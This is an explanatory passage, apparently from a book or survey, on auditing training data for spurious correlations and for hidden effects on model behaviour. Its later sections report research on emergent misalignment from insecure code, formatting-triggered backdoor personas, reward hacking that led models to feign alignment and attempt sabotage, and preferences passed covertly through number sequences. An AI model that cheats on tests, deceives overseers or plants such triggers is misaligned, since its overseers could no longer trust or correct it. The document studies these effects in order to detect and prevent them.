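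Zech and colleagues found that a rule using only the hospital each image came from scored 0.861 on their test images. Their neural network, which used the images themselves, scored 0.931 on the same test, which is less impressive given the rule's score. Within each hospital, where knowing the source doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

Accuracy above chance is a warning sign that needs an explanation, though the cause is sometimes harmless. Chance here means the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which can be high on an unbalanced dataset. A score at chance level is only mildly reassuring, because a more expressive model might find clues that a simple one missed.

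### Predicting the source from the input

Removing the hospital's name from the records does not help if a model can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone. On images not used in training, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

One clue to an image's origin was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. Cropping it out would not have hidden the origin. The researchers divided images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because of differences in scanning, processing or compression.

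Data that appears to come from a single source can also contain several. Another network correctly separated all 6,254 of Mount Sinai's test images into inpatient and emergency department images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency patients (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

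A recognisable source is dangerous only if it also predicts the label. To test this, the team built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital system, always with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
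| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the source became more informative, the held-out score rose and the score at an unfamiliar hospital fell. Reversing the imbalance had a similar but weaker effect. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its individual scores are imprecise. The experiment is still good evidence that the imbalance itself caused the problem.

For a language model, the equivalent is a classifier that predicts which dataset a prompt came from. It will nearly always succeed from the topic alone, since coding prompts mention code. The test becomes informative if the inspector limits it to prompts on similar topics, where only style and formatting can reveal the source.

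### A statistical test for single words

Once an inspection covers thousands of words, some will be lopsided by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test that accounts for this. They argue that in a language understanding task no single word should carry information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. Suppose a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them in examples with a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. Then

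z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the number of such deviations between the observed and expected shares.

Take a word found in 400 examples of a dataset with three equally common labels. If 200 of these examples have the same label, p̂ is 1/2 and p₀ is 1/3:

z = (0.5 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 400) = 0.1667 / 0.0236 ≈ 7.1.

For one word chosen in advance, z would exceed 2.33 by chance less than 1% of the time. But if an inspector tests 10,000 harmless words, about 100 will exceed that threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million. This raises the threshold to about 4.75, still well below 7.1. Testing every word against all three labels takes 30,000 tests and raises the threshold only to about 4.97.

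Solving the formula for p̂ gives the share at which the test flags a word, using the threshold of 4.75:

| Examples containing the word | Share in one class needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 35.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 33.6% |

The test therefore finds weak links between common words and labels, which a ranking by share alone would miss. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and flagged a very large number of them, including "there" and "near" for entailment. A high z shows only that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, so an inspector should report the share as well.

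Collecting more data in the same way does not remove these correlations. Gardner and colleagues model a dataset with two labels, where writers associate a word with one label and discard a fraction r of the examples that pair it with the other. As the dataset grows, the proportion of examples containing the word that have the associated label approaches 1/(2 − r). If writers discard one such example in five, that proportion is about 56%, and a larger dataset only makes the bias easier to detect.

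### Letting models propose the features

All these checks require someone to decide what to count. Language models can now suggest features by reading the data. The simplest approach is to show a model some examples and ask what distinguishes the classes, but the model processes only a small sample and may miss weaker patterns.

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that represents each text as a list of numbers and searches for a numerical direction that helps explain the labels. The method sorts the texts along that direction and prompts a language model to propose descriptions of what those at one end have in common, such as "is sports-related". A language model then checks which texts fit each description, and the method keeps a description whose matches closely track the texts' positions along the direction. It repeatedly tries to replace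 the least useful description.

The team tested whether the method could recover the definitions of 20 classes of news article they had built, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. They scored it by F1, which is high when a description matches most of the right texts and few wrong ones, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The method averaged 0.73, against 0.51 for asking a language model directly. On a related task, describing groups of similar texts in five datasets, it scored 0.64 against 0.27. These experiments used GPT-3.5 to propose descriptions, so either approach may do better with newer models.

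The descriptions can be inaccurate. For a group of texts about artists, the closest description was about music, with an F1 of only 0.37. Inspectors should read the matching texts before they trust a description. The method is also slow because a language model must check every text against every candidate description. Some of the descriptions the method returns are redundant.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass every text through a language model and apply a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into many separately readable concepts (explained in a later section). Their autoencoder had 61,521 labelled concepts. Each text is marked for the presence or absence of all of them at once, so the inspector can search for pairs of concepts that occur together unexpectedly often without asking a new question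 for each feature.

The score for a pair of concepts i and j is

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

where p(i, j) is the share of texts containing both. It is 0 when the concepts are independent and 1 when they always occur together. Pairs such as "dog" and "pet" also score highly, so the team kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

Researchers tested a search for correlations by planting ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the planted texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The search found these pairings. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts was unreliable, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. In a set of real internet comments, the search linked offensive language to race,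 gender and religion. In the Pile, a large text collection, it linked question-and-answer text to software, because one of the Pile's main sources is a question-and-answer site popular with programmers.

In a separate task, describing how datasets differ, prompting language models directly cost two to eight times as much as this approach. The approach has since revealed an odd link in real training data between mathematical prompts and a stock phrase in the answers, which a later section covers.

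NPMI's formula gives two concepts a perfect score of 1 if each appears in only one text and it is the same text. Because such a match can be a coincidence, an inspector needs to see how many texts each score is based on and to read some of them.

### How an inspection goes wrong

The set of 61,521 concepts is incomplete. Jiang and colleagues note that it depends on what the autoencoder learned in its own training, and that its supplier had removed many harmful concepts, so an inspector looking for harmful content could miss some. Checks based on sources cannot find a correlation that holds in every source. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which treat a collapsed lung and often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. A model might learn to detect the tube, do well at several hospitals, and miss patients who have not been treated yet.

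Testing features one at a time can also miss correlations that involve a combination of features. Suppose a preference dataset has 400 English and 400 French prompts, each with two responses, one of which has a bulleted list. Raters choose the response with the list for 300 of the English prompts but only 100 of the French ones. Overall, lists win half the time, so z is 0. For the English prompts alone, with p₀ = 1/2, z is 10. A model could learn to use lists in English and avoid them in French, even though neither the language nor the presence of a list predicts the raters' choice on its own.

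Partial-input models miss correlations that depend on more than one part of the input. In SNLI, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise for 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other examples. A model trained only on hypotheses cannot use that clue. In principle, one could test every pair of features. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, but the threshold corrected for the number of tests rises only from 4.75 to about 6.25. The harder problems are that most pairs are too rare to test and that there are too many results for anyone to read.

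False alarms are also common. The formula for z assumes that examples are independent, so z can come out too high when a dataset contains near-copies or several examples by the same writer. Some flagged correlations are also part of the language itself. Gardner and colleagues applied their test to phrases where a model must decide whether words such as "with forks" belong to the verb or the noun. The test flagged the combination of "have" and "of", where grammar almost always determines the answer.

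Other flagged correlations are false alarms only for some purposes. For example, reviewers usually like the films they call "amazing". Gardner and colleagues would remove that correlation from a test of language understanding, because a competent reader also understands "hardly amazing". A company that only wants to classify ordinary reviews has good reason to keep it. An inspector can group the flagged correlations by the four kinds of objection that Bell and Wang found.

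Finally, a correlation in the data can have little effect on the model. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models a single word as input and compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 lowest. The model trained on SNLI was on average 8 to 15 percentage points more confident in the label when given the high-z words. The difference was 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size. The comparison is rough, because one-word inputs are unnatural and the two models differed in design as well as data. But it suggests that deleting every example behind a flag would often remove useful data to prevent a problem that would not have occurred. Inspectors can instead rank the flags by likely harm and use the list when testing the trained model.

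## When harmless-looking data changes behaviour broadly

The checks in the previous section look for input features that predict a label or reveal a source. Some datasets pass these checks and still change a model's behaviour on subjects far from their own. In some, a careful reader can see a narrow flaw but would not expect its effects to spread. In others, every example is harmless when read alone, or contains only numbers.

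### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025; published in *Nature* in January 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other language models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that an attacker could exploit. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. After this training the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, which is the emergent misalignment mentioned earlier. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

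The headline rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4o was 20%, measured on eight questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original researchers picked these eight afterwards because the answers to them showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

To rule out the effects of fine-tuning in general, Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same requests. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated this comparison on four models. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better aligned:

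| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the code being insecure. It is 52 points for GPT-4.1 and between 21 and 30 for the others. The two Qwen models also lost some alignment after training on secure code.

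Another control kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the standard questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original dataset.

The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the broad change. The two datasets differ in how the answers relate to the requests. A security scanner run on the answers would flag the same problems in both, so a reviewer has to read each answer with its request and ask what sort of assistant would respond that way.

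The control also turned out to cause some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational version, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain test questions. When they put each question inside a message about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

The same team found that mixing in good data can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for the answer as a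 Python string.

In ordinary development, a few bad examples are usually mixed in with many good ones, so this hidden form is probably more likely. A reader who finds flawed examples should therefore write down what accompanies them, such as a topic, a format or a stock phrase, because later tests need to include those cues.

### Harmless facts that add up

Betley and colleagues went further in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), where one of the datasets contains only harmless answers. It has 90 questions about personal matters, each with an answer that matches the biography of Adolf Hitler. For example, the assistant names Wagner as its favourite composer. No single answer identifies Hitler. Each of the 90 questions also includes an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The researchers added about 3,000 ordinary questions and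 mathematics problems without that instruction, with answers the model had written itself, so the biographical answers made up about 3% of the data.

GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well. When a prompt contains the formatting instruction, which has nothing to do with politics, the model takes on the persona. In the runs by Dubiński and colleagues, it then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned.

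A filter that judges examples one at a time would find nothing to reject here. A person could still find the problem by counting formats, pulling out the 90 examples that share the unusual one, and asking who would give all of these answers. This search depends on the shared format, because without a common marker no single count would separate the 90 answers from the rest.

In another experiment from the same work, the training data gave only outdated names for bird species. GPT-4.1 then answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by treating the telegraph as a recent invention. The effect varies greatly between models. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the original researchers found it much weaker in an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

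### Cheating on real training tasks

Researchers deliberately built a peculiarity into each of these datasets. The case closest to real training is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by making a program's tests report success when the program does not work. The team taught a model about such tricks through additional documents or instructions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used in production training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded these behaviours.

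The documents and instructions mattered because, by the formula for the best policy, a reward can only amplify behaviour a model already produces. A model whose pretraining text described cheating may cheat without them.

Later conversational safety training made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. Dubiński and colleagues see this as the same dependence on context that they found with fish recipes and Python strings.

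Other results are milder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which fine-tuning two smaller Qwen models on examples of reward hacking had little or no effect.

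In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so before training a reader has only the tasks and the scoring code. It is useful to check whether these allow a wrong answer to get full marks. Once training begins, the highest-scoring attempts are worth reading first, since any successful cheating will be among them.

### The persona explanation

Training a model on insecure code can lead it to praise Nazis. The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that later training selects among them. A malicious or careless character is more likely than a good assistant to hand over insecure code without a warning, so training on such code strengthens that character and brings out the rest of its behaviour.

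This could happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds of the model playing a malicious character rather than its usual assistant start at 1 to 999, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. Each training example of such an answer multiplies the odds by ten, so after three examples the two characters are about equally likely. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds stay at 1 to 999. This arithmetic accounts for both the broad change in behaviour and its absence in the educational control, although training does not literally update odds this way.

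Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the training data did not have to be code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder for people reviewing the data to spot.

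They then looked for the character inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million concepts. They picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. To see which of these changed behaviour, they increased each one in the original GPT-4o and reduced it in the misaligned versions. The concept with the strongest effect, which they labelled a "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong concepts concerned sarcasm.

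The bad answers in the fine-tuning data came from a language model instructed to be wrong, so a model trained on them might simply have copied that model's attitude. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, rewarding it for wrong answers. This model had no such text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

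Costa and Vicente propose that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 different people and fill in a questionnaire about moral values. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Since secure code produced a large part of the shift, some of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can move towards a bad character while its other characters become cruder.

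If the persona account is right, the character implied by the answers predicts a flaw's consequences better than the flaw's subject, which is a poor guide. But that character is hard to judge reliably. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, found that leading language models shown 100 training examples predicted the resulting failures little better than chance. The next section discusses this problem.

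### How large and how lasting

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open-weight models on the insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. However, Wang and colleagues cite work with other narrow datasets in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A small model that resists insecure code may therefore still become misaligned when trained on bad advice.

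Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven runs with misalignment, the last saved version without it had completed an average of 93% of the intended learning. They conclude that training for too long causes the misalignment. A reader of the dataset cannot see this, because the same 6,000 examples can produce a sound model or a misaligned one depending on when training stops.

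*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. A loss of ability can also look like a change in values when only the rate is reported.

The evidence conflicts on how long the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an equally quick recovery when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The recovered model even resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again.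 They fine-tuned only one model, but their result is a warning that even a feature as easy to measure as length can distort conclusions about a model's values.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Its answers to the standard questions became almost entirely normal. When the prompt also asked for a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, which is rare but still about ten times the rate without that request.

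### Number sequences that carry a preference

In all of these cases, the data contains something that a close reader could notice. In July 2025, and later in *Nature*, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect they named subliminal learning, in which a model can pass a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They first told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal or person and thought about it all the time. Then they had it continue random sequences of numbers 30,000 times. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, and the team kept 10,000 sequences. They used these to fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction.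 A control student learned from numbers that the uninstructed model had written. In the most extreme case, the control student of Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%.

The team also looked for the preference in the numbers. The panda-loving teacher's numbers and the control numbers favoured runs of consecutive digits, such as 123, to the same degree. A simple classifier trained to separate the two sets reached an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A stronger classifier might do better, but a person reading the sequences would not be able to tell them apart.

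The signal seems to lie in the rare positions where teacher models with different traits would write different numbers, according to earlier work summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys it.

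Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the student needs the same starting point as the teacher. Let θ be the shared starting parameters, and let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On some set of inputs, such as requests for numbers, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by approximately Jd, where J records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. A student that starts at θ and takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs changes its own parameters by

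s = η·JᵀJd.

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

d·s = η·‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. It moves towards the teacher unless Jd is zero, which would mean the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. If the teacher got its trait from a small training step to improve some measure, the student's step also improves that measure or leaves it unchanged.

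For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, where a is its liking for owls, and its output on number tasks is 0.5a + 2b. Raising the teacher's a by 0.1 raises its number output by 0.05. The student is trained only on this higher number output. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one training step towards that output raises the student's b by 0.01 and its liking for owls, a, by 0.0025. If a different model computed its number output as −0.5a + 2b, started from the same output as the student and took a step towards the same teacher output at the same learning rate, its a would fall by 0.0025.

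The guarantee rests on strong assumptions: teacher and student must start from the same parameters, the teacher's change must be small, and the student must imitate the teacher's full outputs. It covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it does not extend to a long training run, in which later steps can drift in other directions. The main experiments also differed from this setup, because the teacher was given an instruction with no change to its parameters, and the student saw sampled numbers rather than full outputs.

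In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for cases where the teacher is instructed to have a trait. They found that the instruction works much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning the student on the numbers the teacher wrote gives it a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. The explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four animals, adding the vector to the model did not change its stated preference, and none of those preferences passed to students. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the effect rarely crosses between them.

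It is uncertain how often this would happen outside an experiment. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues likewise saw the trait transfer only with LoRA-style training. It is unclear whether this holds for the commercial models in the original study, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

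Whether a student shows the trait can also depend on its opening instructions. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it named the wolf, the teacher's favourite, in up to 97.9% of its answers. With an instruction that called it Qwen, it did so in 0.9%. A test that uses different instructions from the training data could therefore miss the trait entirely.

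The effect, when it occurs, extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers picked up a hidden tendency to cheat at a game and tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits along a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, and found that traits that reached the first student faded slowly or held steady.

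An inspector can learn more about data like this from a record of its origin than from its text. The row for each source should list the model that wrote the data, the instructions it was given and any fine-tuning it had already undergone. If that model shares a starting point with the one being trained, the inspector should also test the model that wrote the data for unwanted traits, even if it produced only numbers.

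## Forecasting what a model will learn before training it

Developers usually find out what a dataset teaches a model by training the model and testing it. If the tests reveal a problem, they often add safety training. Chen and colleagues warn that adding more after each failure can fit the model to the tests that exposed the failures, and may even teach it to hide its misbehaviour. If developers could forecast the problem before training, they could change the data instead. Someone reading the data carefully can still miss a pattern, as with the number sequences that carried a preference, so forecasting methods also use the untrained model's internal activity or the results of earlier training runs.

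### Adding the data to an untrained model's activity

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast a dataset's effects without changing any of the model's parameters. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, which researchers call a hidden state. The team ran the training examples through the untrained model, kept the hidden state at the last token of each example, and averaged these over all n examples, separately for each layer:

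h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

They then asked the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and added the average to its activity while it answered:

new activity = old activity + α·h.

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the data push the model's activity slightly towards pandas, the addition should make the model name pandas more often. The forecast is the share of answers that name pandas.

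The team tested this on data from models instructed to love pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City, after filtering out examples with a visible link to the subject. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject.

| Subject | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
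| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the rise. The method predicted rises of 12.4 points for pandas and 12.6 for Reagan, while the real rises were 16.6 and 89.0 points, so the size of a forecast is a poor guide to the size of the real rise. A keyword search and GPT-4o both found nothing in the same data, even though GPT-4o had been told that preferences can pass through hidden signals.

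For New York City, even the direction was wrong. Training on ordinary data, without the hidden preference, lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. The fall therefore probably came from fine-tuning in general, and the method did not anticipate it for either dataset. (The paper prints a forecast of 0% whenever the predicted change is below a threshold, so its zeros for ordinary data mean "no notable change".)

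The strength of this evidence also depends on how α was chosen. In a Reagan test with 32 examples, the forecast was 18.8% at α = 1 and 21.4% at α = 2, but only 3.2% at α = 3, where the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The team searched values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best" result. According to the appendix, this came from the α that brought out the behaviour most while the model still wrote coherently. A developer could follow that rule without knowing the real outcome, but could never use it to forecast a fall. The range includes α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate can't be below the starting rate. If "best" instead meant closest to the real outcome, the table would overstate the method's accuracy, because developers don't know that outcome before training. A fairer test would choose α using some datasets and then forecast the effects of training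 on others.

A further experiment suggests that it is useful to try subtracting the average, as well as adding it, before trusting a forecast. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of prompts designed to provoke them. Adding the average from a harmless instruction dataset that included safety topics, at α = 2, raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, but subtracting it raised the rate to 48.00%. Since both changes raised the rate, the rise probably came from disturbing the model and not from the content of the data. For a similar dataset without safety topics, adding the average raised the rate to 52.10% and subtracting it left the rate almost unchanged at 40.35%, so the content did seem to matter. Actual training on the two datasets raised the rate much less, to 41.85% and 44.85% respectively.

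In the preference tests, all the training examples came from a model with the preference, and Wang and colleagues leave mixed data to future work. Mixing is likely to be a serious problem, because if only 3% of the examples carry a trait, like the answers that matched Hitler's biography, their contribution to the average shrinks to 3%. Restoring it would take an α about 33 times as large, and in the Reagan test the model broke down at an α of 3. Averaging each source separately would help if only one source carries the trait. The method also needs a test question, so it can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to ask about.

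### Comparing concepts in chosen and rejected responses

Preference data contains a contrast between chosen and rejected responses, which a plain average ignores. Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to compare the two concept by concept.

A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, the main model they studied, has 4,096 numbers. Few of these stand for a single concept, just as none of the pneumonia network's weights stood for asthma. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a hidden state x as a longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

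z = the k largest entries of (Wx + b), with the rest set to zero

x̂ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to bring the rebuilt state x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of z adds its own direction, a column of D, to the rebuilt state. Because only a few entries can be active at once, the autoencoder does best when each entry captures something that recurs in text, such as a refusal or a web link.

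Limiting how many entries can be active can make the autoencoder describe a hidden state with one concept instead of two. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the state from the first two directions, at strengths 3 and 4. If only one entry may be active, it has to use (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 to rebuild the state exactly.

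The team's autoencoder had about 65,000 entries, with roughly 128 active on each token. A language model read passages where an entry was active and wrote a label for it. The rebuilt states captured 83% of the variation in the hidden states for the preference data, and the comparison can't detect anything that lies only in the other 17%. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which layer and which texts the team used to train the autoencoder, which would matter to anyone repeating the work.)

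They applied it to Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open OLMo models. Some concepts were too narrow to be useful alone. For example, an autoencoder may learn separate concepts for bold text in web formatting and in scientific documents. The team therefore combined concepts that tended to be active in the same texts into 814 groups. They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 clusters with similar content, counting the concepts in both responses together and ignoring which response was chosen. Otherwise the clustering itself would have built in differences between chosen and rejected responses, and finding those differences later would not have been evidence of a pattern in the data.

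Each preference pair then gets a score u for each group of concepts. A concept counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The score u is the average over the group. The main statistic compares pairs inside a cluster with those outside it:

Δ = average u inside the cluster − average u outside it.

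Suppose the average u for refusals is −0.30 in a cluster of requests for crime fiction and −0.02 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.28, which means the preference for compliance over refusal is much stronger in that cluster than elsewhere. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many concepts look preferred in every cluster.

With 814 groups and 512 clusters, there are more than 400,000 values of Δ, and some will be large by chance. The team therefore computed each value separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered rows, and kept it only if the two signs matched. This split-half check is weak on its own, since two random signs agree half the time. The ranking is stricter because it uses the smaller of the two effects, so a result needs a sizeable difference in both halves to rank near the top. Near-copies of one example can still fall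 into both halves and make a result look better supported than it is.

This procedure starts from concepts in the responses and covers the whole dataset. A prompt-specific analysis instead selects the examples whose prompts most strongly express a concept, such as speculative physics, and compares the difference between chosen and rejected responses in those examples with the difference in the rest of the dataset.

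The covariance formula given earlier is a reason to expect these differences to predict behaviour. Under the formula, a property becomes more common during training if it correlates with higher reward, as a concept that is more frequent in chosen responses usually does. But the formula applies to the model's own responses, and a preference dataset often contains responses from other models, so the forecast still needs testing.

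Bhalla and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. They sampled responses before and after training and measured how much each group of concepts had changed. The forecasts from the dataset-wide view had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes. Those from the prompt-specific view had an R² of 0.58. The team suggests that the prompt-specific view did worse because many of its clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

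An R² of 0.9 is strong evidence that the method can forecast broad changes in style and tone. But the prompts in this test came from Dolci, so the result does not show how accurate the forecasts are when users ask about other things. The team also used the autoencoder both to make the forecasts and to measure the changes, so a change the autoencoder can't represent would not have counted as a forecasting error.

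### What the comparison found in Dolci

The most serious finding was that Dolci contains many pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, often because the prompt presents the request as fiction. In one example that Goodfire published, the prompt describes a world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. Standard tests confirmed that the model complied with harmful requests more often after training on Dolci. The same happened with three other models of up to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

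The invented links mentioned earlier could be traced to prompts that asked for resources on sensitive topics. The team discovered that the links were false only by checking the addresses by hand.

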